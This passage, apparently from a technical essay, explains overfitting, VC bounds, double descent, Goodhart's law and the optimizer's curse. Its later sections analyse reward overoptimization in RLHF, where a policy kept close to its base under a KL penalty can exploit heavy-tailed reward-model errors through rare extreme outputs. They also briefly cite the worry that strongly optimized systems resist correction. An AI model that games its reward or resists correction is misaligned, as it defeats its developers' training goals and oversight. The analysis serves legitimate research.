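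The capacity term corrects for the chance that a rule fits the training data partly by luck. If the analyst picks one rule in advance and tests it on 10,000 cases, its error rate on those cases will be within 0.014 of its true error rate with 95% probability. But a learner compares many rules and keeps the one with the lowest training error, and that error is probably low partly by chance. The more rules the learner compares, the larger this effect can be.

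Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labelings instead. Two rules that label every case the same way have the same training error and count as one. Their proof compares the sample of *n* cases with an imaginary second sample of the same size, and a class with VC dimension *h* can label those 2*n* cases in at most (2*en*/*h*)*ʰ* ways. The logarithm of that number is *h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1), which appears in a standard version of the bound:

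true error ≤ training error + √{[*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / *n*}.

This holds for all rules in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If *n* is 10,000 and *h* is 100, the class can label 20,000 cases in at most about 10²⁷³ ways, out of roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible ones.

### Choosing among three classes

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 cases, wants 95% confidence, and has fitted three classes with VC dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000.

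| VC dimension | Training error | Capacity term | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The middle class has the lowest bound, so the analyst keeps its rule, even though the largest class fits the sample much better. (For all three bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each capacity term has to rise by less than 0.001.)

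The analyst has to balance two losses. A small class may contain no good rule, so that even its best one falls short of the best possible rule however much data there is. A rich class probably contains a better rule, but the sample may be too small to distinguish it from rules that fit the sample by luck. These losses resemble bias and variance, although Brown and Ali show that they aren't identical. As with shrinkage, the best amount of restraint decreases as data accumulate. If the training errors stayed the same with a million cases, the bounds for the two larger classes would be 0.13 and 0.11, and the analyst would choose the largest class.

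These bounds are very loose. A coin flip has an error rate of 0.5, so a guarantee that the error is at most 0.65 is worthless. The bound has to hold for any distribution of cases, and for the rule in the class whose training error most understates its true error. Real problems are rarely that bad. With 2,000 held-out cases, analysts could estimate the true error of all three fitted rules to within 0.035 at the same confidence, so they usually choose the class with held-out data instead. The lasting claim of structural risk minimization is that error should first fall and then rise as capacity grows.

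### Double descent

Large neural networks don't fit this account well. As Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Zhang and colleagues drew wide attention in 2016 by showing that image-recognition networks could fit random labels, yet predicted well after training on the real ones. The VC bound is uninformative here. With 10,000 cases, its capacity term passes 1, the highest possible error rate, at a VC dimension of about 3,700, and a class that can fit every labeling of those cases has a dimension of at least 10,000.

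In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) described what happens to test error beyond that point. They took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, computed random wave-shaped functions of each image, and ran a linear regression on these features. With few features, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the regression first fits every training case exactly. The fitted rule had no predictive ability there. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

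Beyond the threshold, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of squares. Adding features allows more perfect fits, so the smallest sum of squares among them falls. In an illustration with ten data points, the size of the coefficient vector (after scaling) was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features looked much smoother. The pattern also appeared in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in small neural networks trained on 4,000 images of digits. The threshold for those networks was near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of training images multiplied by the ten possible digits.

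Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve was still the better guide for many ImageNet networks of the time. They estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, a collection of around a million photographs, and these networks were smaller than that.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger networks. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They first replaced 15% of the labels with random ones, then trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error reached zero, and then fell again. Without the random labels, CIFAR-10 produced a plateau instead of a peak. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories,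 produced a peak even with its original labels.

"Deep Double Descent" defines effective model complexity as the largest number of cases that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so the theory also predicts double descent over training time. In sufficiently large networks, test error did fall, rise and fall again during a single run. Extra data can also hurt performance, because fitting more cases takes a larger model, and this moves the peak in test error toward larger models. On a translation task, some models did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

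### Variance measured directly

A test error curve doesn't show whether bias or variance causes its shape. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured the two separately in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. For each of a range of widths, they trained 50 networks with a single hidden layer, each on a different resampled training set from MNIST, and compared the networks' predictions. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider, even in a version with only 100 training images. Neal and colleagues also point out that the neural-network experiments in Geman and colleagues' paper didn't show variance increasing with the number of hidden units, although that paper said it does.

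Two networks trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random values. Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks per width, using ten random starts on each of ten data samples, to separate the variance due to random starts from the variance due to sampling. The variance due to random starts fell as width increased, which accounts for the fall in total variance. The variance due to sampling rose slowly and then leveled off.

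This is weaker evidence against the classical view than the headline result. Sampling noise grew with width at first, as the classical view predicts, but then unexpectedly stopped growing. The result also applies only to width, since variance followed a different trend when the researchers varied the number of layers.

### A peak that a good penalty removes

Linear regression produces a similar peak, which can be explained algebraically. Suppose there are 500 uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. With fewer than 500 cases, the analyst uses the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives large-sample formulas for this. With *n* cases and *p* inputs, the squared bias is 1 − *n*/*p* and the variance is 0.25*n*/(*p* − *n*). Above 500 cases, least squares has no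 bias and a variance of about 0.25*p*/(*n* − *p*). The table excludes irreducible noise. For comparison, setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 1.

| Cases | Squared bias | Variance | Total error, no penalty | Total error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 550 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

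Going from 250 cases to 450 triples the error of the unpenalized fit because of the weak directions described under ridge regression. With 250 cases, the data cover 250 directions, all reasonably well, and the fit sets the coefficients in the remaining directions to zero. With close to 500 cases, the data cover nearly all the directions but barely vary along a few of them. An exact fit still has to use those few, so their coefficients are almost pure noise.

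A ridge penalty shrinks these coefficients, and in the last column the peak is gone. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that more data never increases the expected error of ridge regression with the best λ when the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal variance. This holds whatever the true coefficients are. The best λ is the number of inputs times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients, which here is 125 at every sample size. They also proved that, with the best penalty, larger models are never worse in a setting where a larger model uses more random combinations of the inputs.

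The proofs depend on those assumptions about the inputs. The paper includes a counterexample in which more data makes even the best-tuned ridge regression worse, using inputs that are not normally distributed and noise that varies between cases. For convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition, the evidence that a tuned penalty removes the peak is experimental. Still, OpenAI's summary of the 2019 experiments describes double descent as occurring without early stopping or regularization. Much of the evidence against the classical curve therefore comes from models trained without the restraint that classical theory recommends.

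### What makes a model larger

The classical theory concerns capacity, but plots of double descent usually have the number of parameters on the horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent in the simpler methods comes from using parameter count in place of capacity. In their forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree couldn't grow any further, they added more trees, and averaging more trees reduces variance. Each change alone gives an ordinary curve, either a U or a steady decline. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

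Curth and colleagues found the same thing in linear regression, where the switch is harder to see. Once there are more features than cases, the data cannot determine any more coefficients. The exact fit with the smallest coefficients, using *p* features and *n* cases, gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on *n* combinations of those features. Further features only improve the combinations, which the method builds without using the outcomes. By alternating between adding combinations and adding features, they produced curves with several peaks, located where they chose.

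They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, which reflects how strongly predictions for new cases depend on individual training labels. This number stops rising past the threshold, and the double descent curves become U-shaped when error is plotted against it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the measurement to neural networks on CIFAR-10. The effective number used on test images fell as the networks grew past the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion with another measure, the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine.

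This argument risks circularity, because anyone who tries enough complexity measures will find one that restores the U-shaped error curve. Curth and colleagues mostly avoid this problem for the simple methods, since they predicted where the peak would go and then moved it. The case for neural networks is less complete. A network's effective number of parameters also can't be computed until the network is trained, whereas structural risk minimization needs the classes ordered in advance. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining the results than for choosing a model.

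### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Even if very large models predict well, fitting noise exactly might still make them less accurate. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by what happens to a learning method's error as the sample grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible rule, tempered if the error settles at a higher value, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, becomes as bad as guessing. For example, overfitting is tempered in the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example.

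Kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, can behave in any of the three ways. Its behavior depends on how quickly its ability to represent patterns declines as the patterns get finer. If the decline follows a power law with exponent α and there is no penalty, the error on new observations converges to α times the noise variance. With an exponent of 1.5, the error settles at one and a half times the unavoidable minimum. A decline faster than a power law makes the overfitting catastrophic, and any fixed positive ridge penalty makes it benign. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with it.

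Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and a larger sample did not eliminate the increase. On photographs of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped early came close to benign behavior, while those trained until they fitted every label were tempered. The datasets were moderate in size, and the researchers leave open whether other tasks would give benign or catastrophic results.

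Most earlier proofs of benign overfitting assume that the number of input variables grows with the sample size. Mallinar and colleagues hold it fixed, which they consider more realistic, and find that restraint still helps when labels are noisy. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, concluded from their 2019 experiments that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of models near the interpolation threshold, and they found cases where error at the end of training was lower than its first minimum. Both groups trained on noisy labels, so whether early stopping helps seems to depend on the network and the task. Both created the noise by changing labels at random, so their results do not cover target error.

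### Preferences instead of limits

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory and that double descent was in the physics literature by 1989. In Wilson's view, a learner can predict well with a very flexible class as long as it prefers simple rules within it, so it was a mistake to think that good prediction requires a small class. Wilson's example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of *x*, so it uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In simulations on three problems with varying amounts of data, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial.

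Some older bounds fit this view. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each rule a weight *P*, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √{[ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)] / (2*n*)}.

The bound does not depend on the size of the class. If simpler rules get more weight, ln(1/*P*) for a rule that compresses to *b* bits is at most *b* ln 2 + 2 ln *b*. Suppose the rule with a training error of 0.02 in the earlier example compresses to 1,000 bits. With 10,000 cases, its true error is then at most 0.21, rather than the useless 0.65 from before, even if the class has an infinite VC dimension.

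Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this family to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The bound is informative but loose, since even simple networks can get below 10% on that test. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. The bounds therefore certify that a trained network will predict well, but they don't fully explain why training finds one that does.

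As in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method, the analyst minimizes the sum of training error and a complexity term, but the term now measures the complexity of the individual rule instead of the class. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how gradient descent can create a preference for simpler rules without an explicit penalty. In a linear regression on polynomials, gradient descent finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Features with larger values need smaller coefficients, so the fit favors low powers of *x*.

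### Where the U-shaped curve still holds

Squared error splits into noise, squared bias and variance by a mathematical identity, so no experiment can overturn the decomposition, including those that show double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point and attributes double descent mainly to variance that rises near the interpolation threshold and then falls.

The U-shaped curve in model size is an empirical regularity with exceptions. It describes many smoothing methods well, along with single decision trees and networks too small to fit their data. It fails for wide networks and for forests with more and more trees, where bias and variance can both be low, which is why Wilson calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer. Larger models are not always better, either. In the linear example, if the number of inputs grows while the sample and the total size of the true coefficients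 stay fixed, the variance vanishes but the squared bias rises toward 1, and the model ends up no better than one that ignores the data.

Double descent may also matter little for the largest current systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that ordinary training practices such as early stopping may be why. Wilson adds that many language models do not have more parameters than training data.

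An analyst therefore can't tell from the parameter count alone whether a particular model needs more or less restraint, and still has to use held-out data to decide.

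## Whether restraining the optimization of a proxy is the same trade

Some machine learning researchers regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with training error as the proxy. At first, training error and error on new cases both fall, but later only training error keeps falling. Something similar can happen when a school drills its pupils for a standardized test, if the early practice teaches some mathematics and the later practice teaches only how to score well on the test.

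If over-optimizing a proxy is the same problem as overfitting, the remedies for overfitting should work on it too. A penalty on large coefficients would correspond to a penalty on extreme behavior, such as court fees that rise steeply for companies that file many lawsuits. Adding random noise to a model's inputs during training, as some developers do, would be like giving quizzes on unannounced dates so that pupils can't cram. A short deadline for grant proposals would be a form of early stopping, since applicants would have less time to polish them for the reviewers.

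The main objection is that Goodhart's law covers much more than overfitting. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. In the *extremal* kind, optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low because the wind is too strong for it. In the *causal* kind, someone's intervention changes the relationship. For example, a teacher who edits the grade book raises the grades without improving what students learn. This can happen even if the teacher understands the situation perfectly. In the *adversarial* kind, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. The standard example is a possibly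 apocryphal story from colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

Two readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay that looks for a simple model of Goodhart's law. One called training error a straightforward example of a Goodhart proxy and said validation and regularization are ways to deal with it. The other replied that most of these remedies are specific to overfitting and don't apply to problems in, say, management.

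Sampling noise has little to do with edited grades or cobra farms, so the objection is right about the scope of the law. But restraint may still help with the regressional kind, which most resembles overfitting. Whether it does depends on what is being chosen and on how the random error is distributed.

### Choosing how far to go

Suppose a farmer is deciding how far to raise the fertilizer dose above its usual level. An increase of *x* brings an extra profit of *gx* − *x*²/2, where *g* is the benefit per unit of a small increase and the squared term reflects diminishing returns. The best increase is *g*, which brings an extra profit of *g*²/2. The farmer has only an estimate of *g* from a few test plots. This estimate, *ĝ*, is right on average and has variance *s*². The proxy is the estimated extra profit, *ĝx* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = *ĝ*.

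Now subtract a penalty of λ*x*²/2 for moving away from the usual dose. The penalized profit is highest at *x* = *cĝ*, where *c* = 1/(1 + λ). The *regret* of an action is the profit it loses compared with the best action, which here is ½(*x* − *g*)². Its average over repeated samples is

½[(1 − *c*)²*g*² + *c*²*s*²].

This is half the error of a shrunken mean, so the results for a single mean carry over. The best factor is *g*²/(*g*² + *s*²), which corresponds to a penalty of λ = *s*²/*g*². Early stopping is another way of choosing *c*. A farmer who starts at the usual dose and follows the slope of the estimated profit upward in very small steps reaches (1 − exp(−*t*))*ĝ* at time *t*, so stopping then gives *c* = 1 − exp(−*t*).

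The table shows average profits when *g* and *s* are both 2.

| Shrinkage factor | Estimated profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Beyond a factor of 0.5, the estimated profit still rises while the true profit falls. This is called *overoptimization*, and here it comes entirely from sampling noise. A farmer who acts fully on the estimate earns no more on average than one who never changes the dose.

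As with shrinkage, more data reduces the benefit of restraint. With four times as many plots, *s*² falls from 4 to 1 and the best factor rises to 0.8. The average true profit is then 1.6 with the best restraint and 1.5 with none.

The same methods can be used to choose the amount of restraint. If a second set of plots gives an independent estimate, the profit calculated from it is right on average for any dose chosen using the first set. An agricultural company with many fields could therefore pick the factor with the highest average profit on the second set. If it makes at least three such decisions with normal noise of equal, known variance, it can also use the James–Stein rule, because its total regret is half the total squared error.

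### Picking the best of many candidates

Now suppose that someone has to pick one candidate from a list. The candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ², and each score is the true value plus independent normal noise with variance *s*². Among candidates with a score of *u*, the average true value is

E[value | score = *u*] = [τ² / (τ² + *s*²)] *u*.

The slope is the covariance of value and score, τ², divided by the variance of the score. This is the shrinkage factor from Bayesian ridge regression, and it is always positive. So the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected value, and any restraint makes the expected result worse.

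If there are 100 candidates and both variances are 1, the winner has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. Choosing at random among the top ten would give an average true value of about 1.2, and picking the highest scorer from only ten candidates would give about 1.1. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's average score is about 5.4 and its average true value is about 2.7. The gap between score and true value grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the true value rises by the same amount.

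Even if the noise isn't normal, a candidate's expected true value never falls as its score rises, provided that the noise is independent of the true value, follows the same distribution for every candidate, and has a density whose logarithm is concave. This holds for any distribution of true values. *Constructing Goodhart* argues more loosely that more optimization still helps on average if the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size.

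### The optimizer's curse

The tendency of a winner's score to exceed its value is called the *optimizer's curse*, a name that James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. It arises even if every individual score is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *w* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option with the highest true value. Then

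score(*w*) − value(*w*) ≥ score(*w*) − value(*b*) ≥ score(*b*) − value(*b*).

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *w*, and the second because *w* scores at least as high as *b*. The noise doesn't affect which option is *b*, so the last expression averages zero. The first expression therefore averages at least zero.

In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the options have the same true value and their scores have independent normal noise. The highest score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate gets smaller as the true values move apart, because the best option then gets the highest score more often. (*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for that case, which came from a faulty simulation, and the pattern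 remained.) Errors that options share add less to the overestimate. If two equally good options always have the same error, choosing the higher score causes no overestimate.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, emphasizes that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and not in the decision, so a disappointing result doesn't mean that the choice was wrong. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) relate the error in the estimate to the regret from the decision, for experiments in which a company tests several versions of something and adopts the one with the best score. The regret equals the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own true value, minus the amount by which it exceeds the true value of the best version. For the 100 candidates above, these two amounts are 1.77 and 1.04, so the regret is 0.73. The regret depends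 only on which version the company picks, and in simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret.

A company that wants to forecast the winner's performance does need a correction. When the versions were similar, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another. But such corrections raise the variance of the estimate, and Berman and colleagues warn that a manager may then be unable to tell whether the winner is worth adopting. This bias–variance tradeoff concerns the forecast, not how hard to optimize.

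The same effect makes training error too low, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting. But their consequences can differ, since a wiggly curve may predict worse than a straight line, while the winner among the 100 candidates is still the best choice.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each score with a prior belief about the options, then choose the option with the highest posterior mean. If all options have the same prior and the same amount of noise, this shrinks every score toward the prior mean by the same factor, so the forecast for the winner falls but the order stays the same.

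The order can change if some scores are noisier than others, as it did for the infection rates in El Salvador. In this example, both true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Option | Score | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Someone who goes by the scores picks A and expects 3, but B is the better choice by a full unit.

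A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a similar case with boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled, exactly, as holding 50 coins. The labels on nine others have a random error of up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. The commenter had set the true content of all nine at 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 would have got five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box held.

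Real comparisons often involve options measured with different amounts of noise. A company may have tested one version on a million customers and another on a thousand, and a charity may compare a well-studied program with a speculative one. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving a language model's prompts, applies a separate shrinkage factor to the measured gain from each winning prompt. The noise in those measurements was larger than the estimated spread of the true gains, so the factors were below one half and the correction to the naive total of 29.4% was substantial.

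Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the prior. This matters most when the options differ, because the prior then affects which option ranks first as well as its estimated value. In the example, if the true values had a variance of 100, the expected values would be about 2.9 for A and 2.0 for B, and A would be the right choice. An analyst with data from many past decisions of the same kind can estimate the spread of true values, as the James–Stein rule does, but has to rely on judgment to set the prior for a one-off choice.

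A general limit on optimization would be a poor substitute for this correction. Choosing at random among the few top scorers, for example, penalizes precise and noisy candidates alike, whereas the correction targets the noisy ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the examples so far, very large errors were extremely rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Formally, for every positive *t*, that chance multiplied by exp(*tx*) goes to infinity. An error whose chance of exceeding *x* falls like 1/*x*³ is heavy-tailed, but a normal error is not.

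Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and 99% of scores are exactly right. The remaining 1% have an added error that is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The errors are independent of the true values. The table shows what happens if someone accepts only candidates that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Share of accepted candidates with an error | Average true value |
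|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 42% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.8 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.3 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.03 |

A high score is a good sign up to about 3. A score of 10 is almost certainly due to a large error, because true values that high are far rarer than errors that large. Restraint therefore helps here, even though the errors are random and independent of the true values.

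Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error and true value are independent, that the true value has a finite mean, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having heavy tails. The true value's tail must also be sufficiently lighter than the error's. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average for all candidates, so extreme selection achieves nothing, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also proved a converse for independent errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential. If the true value has a finite mean and no upper bound, its average among accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

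### What a penalty on distance can do

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer starts with a *base policy*, the model before this stage of training, and trains it to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. If the new model produces only the top-scoring 1% of the base policy's outputs, in their old proportions, each is 100 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

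The developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The solution, when it exists, multiplies each output's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the true value and the error are independent and normal, each with variance 1, this raises the average reward by 2/β and the average true value by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β². So the true value grows as the square root of the KL divergence, and lowering β always increases it.

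Kwa and colleagues proved that this generalizes. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), the true value has no upper bound, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the average true value goes to infinity as β approaches zero. They conclude, correctly, that the KL penalty can guarantee good outcomes when errors are light-tailed. But the theorem describes the limit as the penalty vanishes. In the normal case, reducing the penalty always raises the true value, so the penalty isn't what makes the result good.

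When the reward has heavy tails under the base policy, the penalty fails. However small a KL divergence the developer allows, some policy within that limit has an arbitrarily high average reward. To construct such a policy, Kwa and colleagues leave the base policy almost unchanged but give a small extra probability to outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose again that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. The base policy then produces errors above 10,000 one time in a trillion. A policy that produces them one time in a thousand raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is again at least 10 and the divergence is about 0.0003. If the error were normal with variance 1, a divergence of 0.02 could raise its average by at most 0.2.

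If the true value is light-tailed, policies this close to the base policy can be only slightly better than it, however high their reward. This part of the argument doesn't require independence. It also applies to language models that generate one token at a time, if the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty will more likely make both the reward and the KL divergence grow large, which could still produce a high true value. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the average reward is large, a model under such a cap gains less by producing errors less often than by making its errors more extreme and its other outputs worse.

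A bounded reward avoids the problem because its tails can't be heavy. In the earlier table, one could discard scores above 4. But bounding can cause new errors if the true value has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its developers clipped its rewards.

### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

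Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so they also ran an automated search for texts that Starling scored highly. The best of these scored only moderately well, and Llama would almost never have written it. A policy that matched Llama's usual reward 99% of the time and produced this text the other 1% would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. Keeping only about the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own texts would give the same divergence and raise the reward far more.

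This is good evidence that the two models had no easily reachable extreme rewards, but it is weaker evidence about their errors. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The measured reward is the sum of true value and error, and nobody measured the error separately. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual, but note that future reward models may have heavier tails.

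### When the error depends on the true value

The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of the theory. Experiments with reward models find overoptimization, which can't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues measured rewards that looked light-tailed, so they think overoptimization probably happens because error and true value are related. Text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also be bad text.

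They give an example of how little dependence it takes. True values are normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for candidates with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The score is unbiased at every true value, and nothing has heavy tails. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to a candidate from the middle group, because only those candidates can have a large error. The average true value of the candidates selected therefore never rises above 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, but the limit is 1, because candidates near the top of the middle group need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.) If every candidate had an independent error of variance 4, the average would grow without limit as the threshold rose, so making the best candidates' scores more accurate has made selection less useful.

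*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence more systematically. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *k*, the average true value at a score of *u* is *u* times (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*k*). This slope is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error, so selection keeps helping. It is negative if *k* is below −*a*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *k* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point, so it is best not to optimize the score at all.

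When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true values, selecting by score can be worse than not selecting at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which true values are positive and average 1, and low true values tend to come with large errors. In one version, candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. If the errors were independent of the true values, heavy tails could at most reduce the average to what it was without selection.

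Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that developers of general-purpose AI need to set a firm limit on optimization, either by stopping early or by restricting a model's capacity. They treat estimation error and a badly specified goal as two sources of the same failure. In their view, nobody can know the tails of the error in advance, so nobody can tell when more optimization becomes harmful.

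This is worrying because the average true value in the earlier table drops by almost half between thresholds of 3 and 4. But someone who can't locate that point can't tell whether a given limit lies before or after it, and a limit set far too early gives up most of the benefit. Maier and colleagues' case for a limit therefore depends on how much worse it is to stop too late than too early. They argue that it is much worse, because they expect strongly optimized systems to resist correction.

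### When restraint is the same trade

The best option is the one with the highest expected true value given all the evidence. Restraint helps only if it leads to a choice closer to that option than maximizing the raw score would.

In the farmer's case it does. Suppose the farmer believes, before testing, that *g* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². After testing, the expected profit from an increase of *x* is

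[τ² / (τ² + *s*²)] *ĝx* − *x*²/2,

which is highest at a shrunken dose. The error in the estimated profit is (*ĝ* − *g*)*x*, so it grows with the distance from the usual dose, and large changes need a bigger correction than small ones. This is the two-option example again, with a continuous range of options and more noise in the bolder ones.

When a proxy's error comes from a finite sample and grows as the action moves away from the default, as it does for the farmer, restraining the proxy's optimization is the same trade as the bias–variance tradeoff. Penalties, early stopping and held-out data then work as they do in regression.

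Restraining the optimization of a proxy is not a bias–variance tradeoff when the candidates come from one population and their scores have equal, independent, normal noise. Restraint then has a downside but no benefit, although the winner's score still needs shrinking before anyone uses it as a forecast.

Neither description covers heavy-tailed errors. A limit on the score can help, but it works by rejecting implausibly high scores, and the best limit depends on how common extreme errors are. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't impose such a limit, because a model can keep the divergence small and still get enormous rewards on rare outputs.

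If extreme errors arise independently in each measurement, as when a clerk mistypes a number, scoring the top candidates again exposes most of them. Rescoring doesn't expose the errors of a fixed reward model, even if its errors look random from one text to the next, because the model gives the same text the same score every time.

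## What restraint does when the target itself is wrong

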